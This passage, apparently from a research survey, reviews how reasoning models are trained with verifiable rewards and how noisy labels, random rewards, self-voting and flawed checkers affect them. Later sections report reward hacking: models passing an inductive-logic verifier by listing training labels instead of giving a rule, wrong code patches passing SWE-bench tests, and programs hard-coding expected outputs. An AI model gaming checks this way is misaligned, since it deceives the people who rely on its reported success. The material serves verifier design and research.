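Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested a wider range of tasks and errors. They used a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to write the traces, then trained smaller models on its right answers, its wrong answers or human-written solutions. The table gives the best accuracy that a two-billion-parameter Gemma student reached during training.

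| Task | Human solutions | Teacher's wrong answers | Teacher's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown (number puzzles) | none available | 16% | 36% |

Students trained on the teacher's wrong answers did better than students trained on correct human solutions, on all three tasks that had human solutions. Chandra and colleagues attribute this partly to style, because a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. When they had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions to the competition problems, the student's accuracy rose from 17% to 20%.

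Comparing the teacher's right and wrong answers is a better test of whether correctness matters. The difference between training on right and wrong answers was small on word problems and large on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A Countdown solution needs an exact sequence of operations, so students learn less from a failed attempt. Even so, students that had solved none of these puzzles without examples learned to solve 16% to 21% of them from wrong answers alone.

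Chandra and colleagues also asked the teacher for thoroughly flawed solutions to the competition problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these in different proportions with traces that reached the right answer.

| Share of traces that were thoroughly flawed | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The student had scored 12% before training, so learning only from thoroughly flawed traces made it worse. Training on the teacher's ordinary wrong-answer traces had raised the student's score to 19%. The benefit of fine-tuning therefore depends on how much of the reasoning is sound, and the final answer is only a rough guide to that. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the teacher's right-answer traces and judged four to be fundamentally flawed. Six of the ten wrong-answer traces they read had only minor problems.

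Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) also report better results without filtering for *Hint Tuning*, their method for teaching models to write shorter traces. A model trained on all 1,000 of their traces scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME and 53.3% on HMMT, another mathematics competition. A model trained on only the 421 traces with right answers scored 43.3% and 33.3%. This is weak evidence that wrong answers help, because filtering removed more than half the data, including many of the longest traces on hard problems, and each test had only 30 questions. Both models also did worse on the AIME than the original model, which scored 73.3%.

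A result from reading comprehension suggests the opposite. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on another model's traces for general reading questions, then tested it on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. Some BBQ passages don't contain the answer, and the model should then say so instead of guessing from a person's age, religion or nationality. The table shows accuracy on the nationality questions.

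| Traces used for fine-tuning | Answer not in the passage | Answer in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 68.8% |
| Right answers only | 80.4% | 94.5% |
| Right and wrong answers | 57.3% | 82.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 13.7% | 15.0% |

The model trained on wrong answers lost most of its ability to find an answer stated in the text. The results for age and religion were similar. Kabra and colleagues tested the effect of wrong answers on only one student model and did not establish why the effect was so large. One possible reason is that answering a reading question mostly means finding the relevant words, so a model can learn little from a trace that picks the wrong ones. A long mathematical solution, by contrast, can contain one error and still include many useful steps.

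### Why reinforcement learning is different

Ordinary fine-tuning makes every token in a trace more likely. Yu and colleagues' traces averaged 1,337 tokens, and a local mistake may take up only a few of them. The mistakes also differ from problem to problem, while the teacher's habits, such as breaking a problem into parts, recur throughout the data. The student can therefore learn the habits without learning any particular mistake.

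In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training traces, and the reward alone determines which behaviors become more common. If a bad behavior is rewarded, the updated policy produces it more often in the next group of traces, so it is rewarded more often too. Training on a fixed set of a teacher's traces doesn't create this feedback loop.

The earlier formulas for sound and unsound traces show the effect of a wrong reference answer. Suppose again that 40% of the traces on a problem are sound, but the reference answer is a mistake that the policy often makes. Unsound traces reach it 20% of the time and sound traces never do. The average reward is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Sound traces now have an average advantage of −0.37 and unsound ones +0.25, so the update favours unsound reasoning.

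### Wrong labels drawn from the policy's own mistakes

Some early experiments seemed to contradict this reasoning. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on reference answers that were supposed to be entirely wrong, taken from the model's own mistakes. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by up to 24 points.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 of these supposedly wrong labels and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one stored reference, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. They used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to every problem, then compared each supposedly wrong label with the list, using math-verify and a language-model judge. They removed 16.4% of the labels, which left 12,769 problems.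 Finally, they checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand and found no errors.

They then trained the same Qwen model on the cleaned set of wrong labels. It scored lower than a model trained on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on the AIME and 8.5 on the AMC, an easier competition. It also did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box, so it learned nothing useful from the wrong labels beyond the format.

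With a single attempt per problem, the model trained on wrong labels was still slightly more accurate than its base model. With several attempts, it was up to 6.1 points less accurate, so it had lost the ability to solve some problems that the base model could occasionally solve. Its traces had also become shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME problems, compared with 1,343 for the model trained on right labels.

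Zhu and Kang attribute the damage to a loop in which training reinforces the policy's existing mistakes. The average training reward was about two and a half times as high with wrong labels as with right ones, because the policy already tended to give those wrong answers. Its outputs also became less varied, so it had fewer chances to find a better solution.

Fewer wrong labels did less harm, but Zhu and Kang found no safe level. The average loss in accuracy across the benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. They tried five variants of GRPO with half the labels wrong, and none recovered the lost accuracy. One variant corrects for known error rates, but it failed even when given the true rate. It assumes that errors are equally likely on every question, whereas these errors depended on how difficult each question was for the policy.

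Human errors in a real dataset had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

Random labels did more damage than the policy's own mistakes. When each reference answer was an unrelated number, such as a random integer between 1 and 1,000, the trained model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below its base model. This is probably because hardly any rollout will match a random number, and one that does is almost certainly wrong. Like the lone false positive in the earlier example, that rollout gets the highest possible advantage.

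### Random rewards

Unlike a random label, a random reward accepts or rejects each rollout by chance, regardless of the answer. By the earlier formulas, the policy should learn nothing about mathematics from it. But Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which was too recent to have been in its training data.

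Researchers have proposed three explanations. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 can't fall below 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore restricts decreases for this token but not increases. Random increases and decreases no longer cancel out, so the model writes more of what it already tends to write. For Qwen, this included reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to help.

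The second explanation is that the model had seen the test questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that rewards unrelated to reasoning quality can switch a model that has seen the questions from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. As evidence, Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on a benchmark the model had not seen, where only correct rewards gave stable gains.

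*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a third explanation, based on the model's strength. A strong model gives fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer of them. This explains why a strong model suffers less harm, but not why it improves. The paper reports that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, and that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. It also reports that some models outside the Qwen family improve.

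Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found evidence that none of these explanations is complete. They took versions of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo2 model saved at different points in its original training and trained them on newly generated arithmetic word problems that the model could not have memorised. Near the end of the main pretraining stage, true rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3. Soon after the start of the next stage, which used more selective data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%.

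To find out whether better rollouts explained the change, Mao and colleagues trained both versions on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. The later version still improved more. It gained an average of 4.5 points on the earlier version's rollouts and 13.7 on its own, while the earlier version gained 0.6 and 2.9. The number of wrong answers rewarded by accident was the same for both, so the difference had to come from the model being trained.

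Mao and colleagues also replaced the text of each question with random tokens, but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer in a set format. Random rewards still raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The policy saw no real problems during training, so training must have made better use of an ability it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that training may have done no more than make the policy produce its existing answers more reliably.

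These gains are too erratic to replace verification. The average gain of 26.8 points came mostly from four of eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across 12 versions of the model from the later stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points on average. A developer would still have to test the runs on problems with known answers to identify the successful ones.

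### Letting the policy vote on the answer

A policy can also supply its own reference answers. In the most common method, the policy attempts a problem many times, and its most frequent answer becomes the label. Rollouts that match that label get a reward of 1. This reward carries information about correctness whenever right answers tend to match one another more than wrong ones do.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zuo and colleagues in which only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose eight rollouts all give wrong answers, two of them answering 12 and the other six each giving a different answer. The label is then 12, which is wrong, but six of the eight rewards are still correct because those six rollouts get 0.

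This high reward accuracy is less reassuring than it looks, because both accepted rollouts in the example are wrong and the six correct rewards only make other wrong answers less likely. If the policy repeats the mistake, training has made that mistake more likely to win the next vote.

Voting can still help for a while. Zuo and colleagues used it to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%. Gupta and Joshi suspect the model had seen this benchmark, among others, in pretraining, so the size of the gain may not be typical.

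Longer training on larger sets of problems has gone badly. He and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, compared several rewards that a model computes from its own outputs, including majority votes. All of them made the policy more confident in the answers it already preferred, and training eventually collapsed with every one, by roughly 1,000 steps in even the most stable settings. In one run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. The training reward kept rising because a policy that always gives the same answer always matches the majority vote. In another study, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its reward rose.

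Average accuracy may not reveal the damage at first. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments on three models in which accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%. The models became more consistent on problems they usually got right, and stopped producing the occasional right answer on the others.

Some developers reward the policy's confidence in its own output instead of its agreement with a vote. This removes the need to compare answers, but confidence has the same weakness. When one group measured confidence with a fixed model, the policy learned to exploit it after about 100 steps. Updating that model along with the policy kept training stable for the experiment's 150 steps, but Gupta and Joshi report that longer runs elsewhere collapsed.

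### How much outside checking is enough

A little outside information can prevent these failures. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers used true labels for 20% of the problems and the policy's votes for the rest. This prevented collapse when they chose which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random.

The reason is probably that a true label changes the reward only where the majority vote is wrong. In one study, the vote was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 problems. At that rate, about three quarters of randomly chosen labels would confirm the vote, and labelling a random 20% of the problems would correct only about a fifth of the wrong votes. Choosing problems where the vote is likely to be wrong corrects many more with the same number of labels. On the 2024 AIME, where the vote was wrong on 73% of problems, random labels would correct a vote more often,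 but many more wrong votes would remain.

Another approach checks the majority answer without a stored correct answer. JURY-RL takes the answer the policy gives most often, translates it into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs, and tests whether it can be proved. Agreement with the majority alone does not earn the full reward. Gupta and Joshi report that for three models this performed about as well as training on true labels. For one of them, the average scores over nine benchmarks were 35.40 and 35.56.

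Even an unreliable check can help if it is used to weight votes rather than filter them. Liao and colleagues checked answers with an external tool and gave more weight to the votes it approved. Only 25% to 39% of the approved answers were right, yet the weighted vote gave better results than an ordinary majority vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark they tested. When they instead discarded every vote the tool did not approve, training got worse. A filter this inaccurate can discard the right answer, which a weighted vote can still select if enough unapproved rollouts agree on it.

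## Checking with programs: answer comparison, tests and solvers

Ordinary code can provide outside information about which answers are right using less compute than any other source. A programmatic checker takes very little compute to run and normally returns the same verdict every time, however persuasively the policy writes, but it tests only what its author thought to include. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier mostly rejects right answers or mostly accepts wrong ones depends on what it checks and who built it. Answer-comparison programs tend to reject right answers written in an unfamiliar form, while test suites tend to accept faulty code when no test exposes the fault.

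### Comparing an answer with a reference

An answer comparer can reject a correct answer because of a fault in extraction, parsing (turning the text into a form code can use) or the equivalence test.

Extraction usually relies on a box or a pair of tags that the prompt tells the policy to put around its answer. Without such a marker, the code can easily miss the answer. On Big-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning task, the usual extraction code searched for fixed phrases such as "So the answer is" and failed when a model worded its conclusion differently. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, told the model to put its answer in tags and also accepted "Alice" where the reference was "(A) Alice". The measured accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 62.7% to 70.4% without further training.

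A checker needs more parsing and equivalence testing for some answers than for others. The last three pairs in the table come from Huang and colleagues.

| Reference answer | Policy's answer | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Conversion of both to numbers |
| The number of ways to choose 4 items from n | n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 | The meaning of the notation, then algebra |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | Conversion between units |
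| π/4 | 45° | The fact that the question asks for an angle |

A checker that compares characters rejects 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. Converting both to numbers solves this case, and a computer algebra system can handle many formulas by checking whether their difference simplifies to zero. A checker that deletes units rejects "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours", because it compares 180 with 3, and it would also accept "3 minutes". The angle is harder still, because a program that receives only the two answers has no access to the question.

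### Recall on harder questions

Huang and colleagues measured how often three widely used checkers fail in this way. The checker in VERL, a training library, mostly compares strings of characters. The Qwen-Math checker and Hugging Face's math-verify can also interpret LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write formulas. The researchers ran all three on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. On a sample of 1,000, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

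| Problem set | VERL recall | Qwen-Math recall | math-verify recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 35% | 58% | 47% |

Precision was 98% or higher throughout, so an accepted answer was almost certainly right. The average recall of 86% given earlier matches the VERL checker's results on the four mathematics sets. The other two checkers averaged 92% and 93%, so reading LaTeX removes almost half of the false negatives. In general science, where answers come from fields such as physics and finance and take more varied forms, even the best of the three rejected more than two in five right answers.

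Recall also fell as the models giving the answers became stronger. On answers from two models that reason at length, math-verify's recall averaged 92%, well below its recall on answers from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to hard questions that only the stronger models can solve, and whose answers tend to be more complicated. Losing recall on these questions is unfortunate because the rejected answer may be the only correct one in its group.

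### The effect of configuration

The same library can behave very differently under different settings. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or multiplying the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number. Every rewrite is correct by construction, so every rejection is a false negative and needs no further judging. Xin tested two settings of math-verify and two other checkers. One of the other two cleans up the text and then compares it, using code descended from DeepSeekMath. The other tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then algebra.

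| Checker | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up and comparison | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Three-stage cascade | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| math-verify, LaTeX setting (the default) | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The simplest checker, which compares text, scores highest partly because Xin graded each checker only on the forms of answer it is meant to handle. It rejected every rewritten set and unreduced fraction, but these didn't count against it. Including them would lower its acceptance rate to about 87%, level with the cascade.

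Most of the failures were trivial. Under its default setting, math-verify accepted one half written in LaTeX but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of that setting's failures. This figure is inflated because about half of the rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation, but the checker still rejected 37% of those and only about 3% of the others. A few lines of code to tidy the text before comparison would therefore prevent most of these errors.

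The cascade's failures were instead parser crashes, which occurred on 12.7% of the rewrites. Its verdicts on the rest were all correct. Training software usually turns a crash into a reward of 0, which has the same effect on the policy as a rejection. A designer who records crashes separately can at least send those answers to another checker.

The cascade also produced false positives because its numerical stage accepts any answer within 0.01% of the reference, a tolerance meant to allow for rounding. If the reference is 10,000, the answer 10,001 is off by exactly 0.01% and passes. When Xin changed whole-number answers by one, the cascade rejected all the changed answers below 10,000 and accepted all those of 10,000 or more. The overall false-positive rate of 16% on this test doesn't show this threshold. The fault would never appear on AIME problems, whose answers never exceed 999, but it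 would affect any counting problem with an answer of 10,000 or more. A checker can avoid it by requiring an exact match whenever the reference is a whole number.

These acceptance rates don't show how often each checker would fail in training, because policies don't write every form equally often. Huang and colleagues found that math-verify had a recall of about 93% on real mathematics answers, compared with 79.9% on Xin's rewrites. A policy can also learn to write the form a checker accepts. If some rollouts in a group end with a full stop and others don't, the accepted form gets the higher advantage and becomes more common. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to box its answers so that math-verify would accept them. Some formatting errors may therefore disappear during training, but the policy first has to write the accepted form by chance, and until then its correct answers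 get no reward.

### Running code on tests

A programming task can have many correct solutions, so the checker runs the program on unit tests instead of comparing its text with a reference answer. Each test consists of an input and the output a correct program should return.

Passing every test shows only that the program works on the tested inputs. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and every test uses positive numbers. A program that starts from zero and keeps the larger value at each step passes them all, but it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers.

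Gaps like this are common even in well-known test suites. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates dropped by as much as 19% to 29%. They also describe an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an attacker that could keep revising its attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. With a single attempt, it succeeded on 18.4%. A policy trying only to solve the task would probably find fewer such patches, but reinforcement learning also gives it many attempts and rewards the ones that pass.

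The code that runs the tests can be at fault too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which proposes testing verifiers on many varied inputs before training, warns against running only tests the policy can see, since a program can pass them by storing the expected outputs. It also warns against treating printed text as proof that a program works, since a program could then pass by printing the expected result without computing it. The tests have to run where the policy's program cannot edit them.

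More tests help only if they are correct. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified and a similar set of tasks, language models wrote new tests to catch wrong solutions that the existing tests accepted, but 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

### What leaky tests did to training

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether such gaps harm a policy trained on them, and registered the main analyses before collecting data. The tasks were short Python problems from MBPP, which has about three tests per problem. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem.

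Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Among the programs that passed a problem's original tests, the share that failed the added tests was the problem's leakiness. Pooled across problems, this share was 15.3%. Zhang then trained the model with GRPO on 250 problems for 400 steps, rewarding it by the original tests in one set of five runs and by the added tests in another, with everything else the same. Zhang used the added tests to score both sets of models on 292 problems that they had not trained on.

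The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On the new problems, the models trained on leaky tests scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 lower. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss below 1.5 points would be acceptable, and the whole interval was within that limit. But training improved both groups only slightly, by about 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and less on HumanEval. A loss of 0.74 points would be about a third of the total gain.

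The effect was small partly because many of the apparent false positives were not really wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the added ones. Only 47.6% were clearly wrong (interval 36% to 61%). In the other cases, an added test rejected correct code or used an input the problem didn't allow, or the program followed a different but reasonable convention or ran out of time or memory. For two other small models, the shares of clearly wrong programs were 45% and 63%.

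Training also left the rate of rewarded false positives unchanged, and untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. This is surprising because in 12% to 14% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so wrong programs received all of the positive advantage. A likely explanation is that the wrong programs had little in common that the policy could repeat. For the problem that produced the most of them, all 55 clearly wrong programs were different. Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers did more harm, but they rewarded specific mistakes that the policy already favoured.

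Zhang then trained the two other models for 800 steps and again found no growth, though the experiment could easily have missed a slow increase in one of them. These results cover small models and short programs. A stronger policy working on longer tasks has more opportunity to find a single trick that passes many test suites.

Even if leaky tests do little harm to a model's ability, they make the training reward misleading. The false positives were also spread very unevenly across problems. They made up 45.9% of rewarded rollouts on the 77 training problems that the initial audit marked as leaky, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Zhang estimates that repairing the tests for 18 problems would remove about half of all false positives.

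### Checking a solution against the rules

A program can check solutions to many puzzles by applying the rules, without a stored solution. For a completed Sudoku grid, it confirms that each row, column and box contains every digit once and that the given digits are unchanged. Some puzzles have several valid solutions, and comparing answers with a single stored solution would reject all the others. To check a plan, a program can simulate its steps, confirming that each one is allowed and that the last one achieves the goal.

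Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLVE* that checking can require far less computation than solving. One of their tasks asks for a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. No fast method is known for finding such a route in general, but a program can easily check that each step follows a connection and no point is missing or repeated. Other tasks are easy to check because the program builds them backwards from an answer. To set an integration problem, it chooses a function, differentiates it and gives the policy the derivative, so it has a valid answer without integrating anything.

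Rules alone are not enough when the task asks for the best solution. In one task from ReSyn, He and colleagues' system for generating training problems, the policy gets a grid of numbers and must find the lowest total for a path from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. Each cell in the table shows its own number, followed in brackets by the lowest total for a path ending there.

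| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 (2) | 7 (9) | 3 (12) | 1 (13) |
| Row 2 | 5 (7) | 1 (8) | 8 (16) | 4 (17) |
| Row 3 | 3 (10) | 6 (14) | 2 (16) | 9 (25) |
| Row 4 | 1 (11) | 4 (15) | 7 (22) | 2 (24) |

The checker fills in the bracketed totals one cell at a time. It takes the smaller of the totals above and to the left, then adds the cell's cost. In row 2, column 2, for example, the smaller total is 7 and the cost is 1, which gives 8. The answer is 24, for the path down the left side and along the bottom. A policy that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the lower cost gets 25. Its path is legal, so a checker that checked only that the path followed the rules would accept it.

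ReSyn's checker stores no answer and solves the problem again each time. Like other checkers that extract answers from responses, it can reject a correct answer because of its formatting. The published code accepts only digits between the answer tags, so it would mark "24." as wrong.

### Code verifiers and model-written answers

ReSyn uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to invent tasks like the grid problem. For each task, the model writes one program that generates problems at five levels of difficulty and another that checks the answers. The pipeline then filters out tasks that are badly specified or whose problems don't get harder as the level rises. He and colleagues generated about 16,000 training problems from the 418 remaining tasks.

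They compared three sources of reward for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen policy. In the first, Claude worked out each answer in words and the checker compared the policy's answer with Claude's. In the second, Claude wrote code to compute the reference answers. The third used the code verifiers. The table shows accuracy on BBH and its successor, Big-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH).

| Source of the reward | BBH | BBEH |
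|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65.9% | 11.2% |
| Answers the model worked out in words | 68.8% | 14.3% |
| Answers computed by the model's code | 74.9% | 14.2% |
| Verifiers written by the model | 75.2% | 14.6% |

On BBH, code scored about six points higher than answers worked out in words. The advantage disappeared on BBEH, but BBEH is a poor test for policies of this size because always giving the most common answer to each kind of task scores 13.1%.

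He and colleagues expected the verifiers to do best because a model can often write a check for a problem it can't solve. The results give little support for this, since computed answers did almost as well on both benchmarks. The benefit seems to come mainly from running code instead of trusting a model's reasoning. The two methods also overlap, because some verifiers, including the one for the grid, compute the answer themselves.

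Task variety mattered about as much as the source of the reward. With the total held at about 16,000 problems, training on 400 tasks gave 75.2% on BBH, compared with 69.9% for 100 tasks and 71.2% for 25.

### Extending programmatic checking to more subjects

Other projects have people write the tasks. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 problem generators with matching verifiers, covering algebra, geometry, logic, graphs, games and other subjects. Settings such as the number of points in a graph control the difficulty. Because the generators can keep producing new problems, a policy can't succeed by memorising a fixed set of answers.

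Skills learned on these tasks sometimes carry over to other subjects. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on algorithmic tasks improved from 23.8% to 52.9% on algebra. Transfer to established benchmarks was less consistent. After training on Reasoning Gym's mathematical tasks, the Qwen model's score on MATH rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but a Llama model of the same size gained only 1.1 points. Both models gained half a point on GSM8K. Qwen's gain on MATH calls for some caution because a related Qwen model improved greatly on part of that benchmark even with random rewards.

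Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 such tasks by hand. Their method, RLVE, starts each task at the easiest level and raises the maximum difficulty whenever the policy solves at least 90% of the problems at the current maximum. This produces more groups with both right and wrong answers than a fixed range of difficulty does, and so fewer groups the policy can't learn from. They tested RLVE on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original training data. RLVE raised the model's average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 points, while continuing the original training raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much compute.

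Code can also support stored answers in subjects where no simple rule defines a solution. Project Loong, described by He and colleagues and released by CAMEL-AI in 2025, attaches code-based solutions to synthetic problems to make their reference answers more reliable. Training then compares the model's answers with these references in the ordinary way. This suits questions whose answers come from a calculation, but the code has to represent the problem correctly, because an error in the code becomes an error in the reference answer.

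In advanced mathematics, a program may be able to check a counterexample even when checking a proof is difficult. A claim that all groups of a certain kind are commutative fails if the policy names one such group and two of its elements whose product depends on their order. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) applies this idea to group theory, ring theory and number theory. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checker for each theorem. To see whether any checkers were wrong, one of the researchers independently judged 177 counterexamples written by trained models, of which the checkers had accepted 101 and rejected 76. The audit traced no error to a faulty checker and found no sign of reward hacking. These checkers did much better than the model-written repair tests for SWE-bench, possibly because a counterexample has a precise definition and a software fix often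 doesn't.

### When the program checks the wrong thing

A checker can work as intended and still reward the wrong behaviour. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied inductive logic problems, in which a model must find the rule behind a set of examples. In a simple case, train 0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train 1 has a blue car and is westbound. The model is told to write a short rule that picks out the eastbound trains by their features, and a good answer would be "A train is eastbound if it has a red car".

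The checker applies the model's answer to the listed trains and tests whether every label is correct. It doesn't compare the answer with a reference, because the same rule can be written in many ways. The answer "train 0 is eastbound" therefore also passes, even though it contains no rule and couldn't classify a new train.

Helff and colleagues detected these answers by renaming the trains and cars while keeping their colours and other features the same. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the original names fails. The table shows results on the 250 hardest of their 1,000 problems.

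| Model | Passed both checks | Passed only before renaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 3% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% |

The original checker would have scored GPT-5 nano at about 77% on problems where it found a real rule only 3% of the time. Some answers were hard to recognise as lists. One answer from GPT-5 had the form of a general rule, but its condition was that the train contained one of several cars identified by name.

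The shortcut became more common on harder problems and with more reasoning. GPT-5 mini never used it at low effort, but used it 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort. Helff and colleagues link the shortcut to RLVR because no model they believed to have been trained without RLVR used it. This comparison is not conclusive, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its models, and the two OLMo 3 models never used the shortcut despite having RLVR training. OLMo 3.1, which was trained for longer with reinforcement learning, used it 13 times.

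Helff and colleagues tested this more directly by training two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the renamed problems. With the original checker, the reward and the score on renamed problems rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renamed problems, the reward and the score stayed close throughout. Each version was run only once, but the difference was large and appeared where it should if the explanation is right.

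Renaming closes this loophole but doesn't guarantee a good rule. A rule could still describe each eastbound train by its own unusual combination of colours and shapes. It would still work after renaming but would probably fail on new trains. A designer could check for this by testing the rule on trains that the policy has not seen.

The contrast with Zhang's study helps explain when a false positive is dangerous. The wrong MBPP programs passed for many unrelated reasons, while listing the labels worked on every problem, so training could reinforce that shortcut repeatedly.

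### Which tasks suit a program

Most importantly, the check should cover everything the task asks for. A Sudoku checker does this, because any grid that satisfies the rules is a solution. Unit tests do this only partly, and label checking doesn't do it at all if the aim is to find a general rule. A designer can look for gaps by trying to write a worthless answer that would pass. Even with a proof checker, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

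The answer also needs a form that code can read reliably, and the designer can often arrange this when writing the question. For example, "How long does the journey take?" can be answered in hours, minutes or words, so the designer can add "Give the time in minutes as a whole number." This is easier in arithmetic than in general science, where a question may have no natural short answer and forcing one may change what the question tests.

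Tasks should be hard to answer correctly by guessing, which is why Stojanovski and colleagues chose tasks with many possible answers. A yes-or-no question is trivial to check, but a policy that guesses will be right about half the time, so the reward is weak evidence of how well it reasons. The access-policy experiment described earlier had this problem.

Finally, the program needs some advantage over the policy. ReSyn's filter accepts a task if code can check an answer without a reference, or if the problem is easy to solve with code but hard for a model reasoning in words. A task with neither advantage depends on a reference answer from a person or another model, and the checker can be no more reliable than that source. If correct answers can also be worded in many ways, as they often can in medicine, no practical set of rules will cover them all.

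## Checking with a language model that is given the reference answer

When correct answers can be worded in too many ways for a program to recognise, a designer can use a language-model judge instead. If the judge also receives the reference answer, it only has to compare two answers instead of solving the problem itself. In *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the accuracy of one 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge fell from 95.8% to 78.9% when the prompt omitted the reference answer.

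The main drawback is that text written by the policy can mislead the judge. Some judges accept replies that contain no answer.

### What the judge receives and returns

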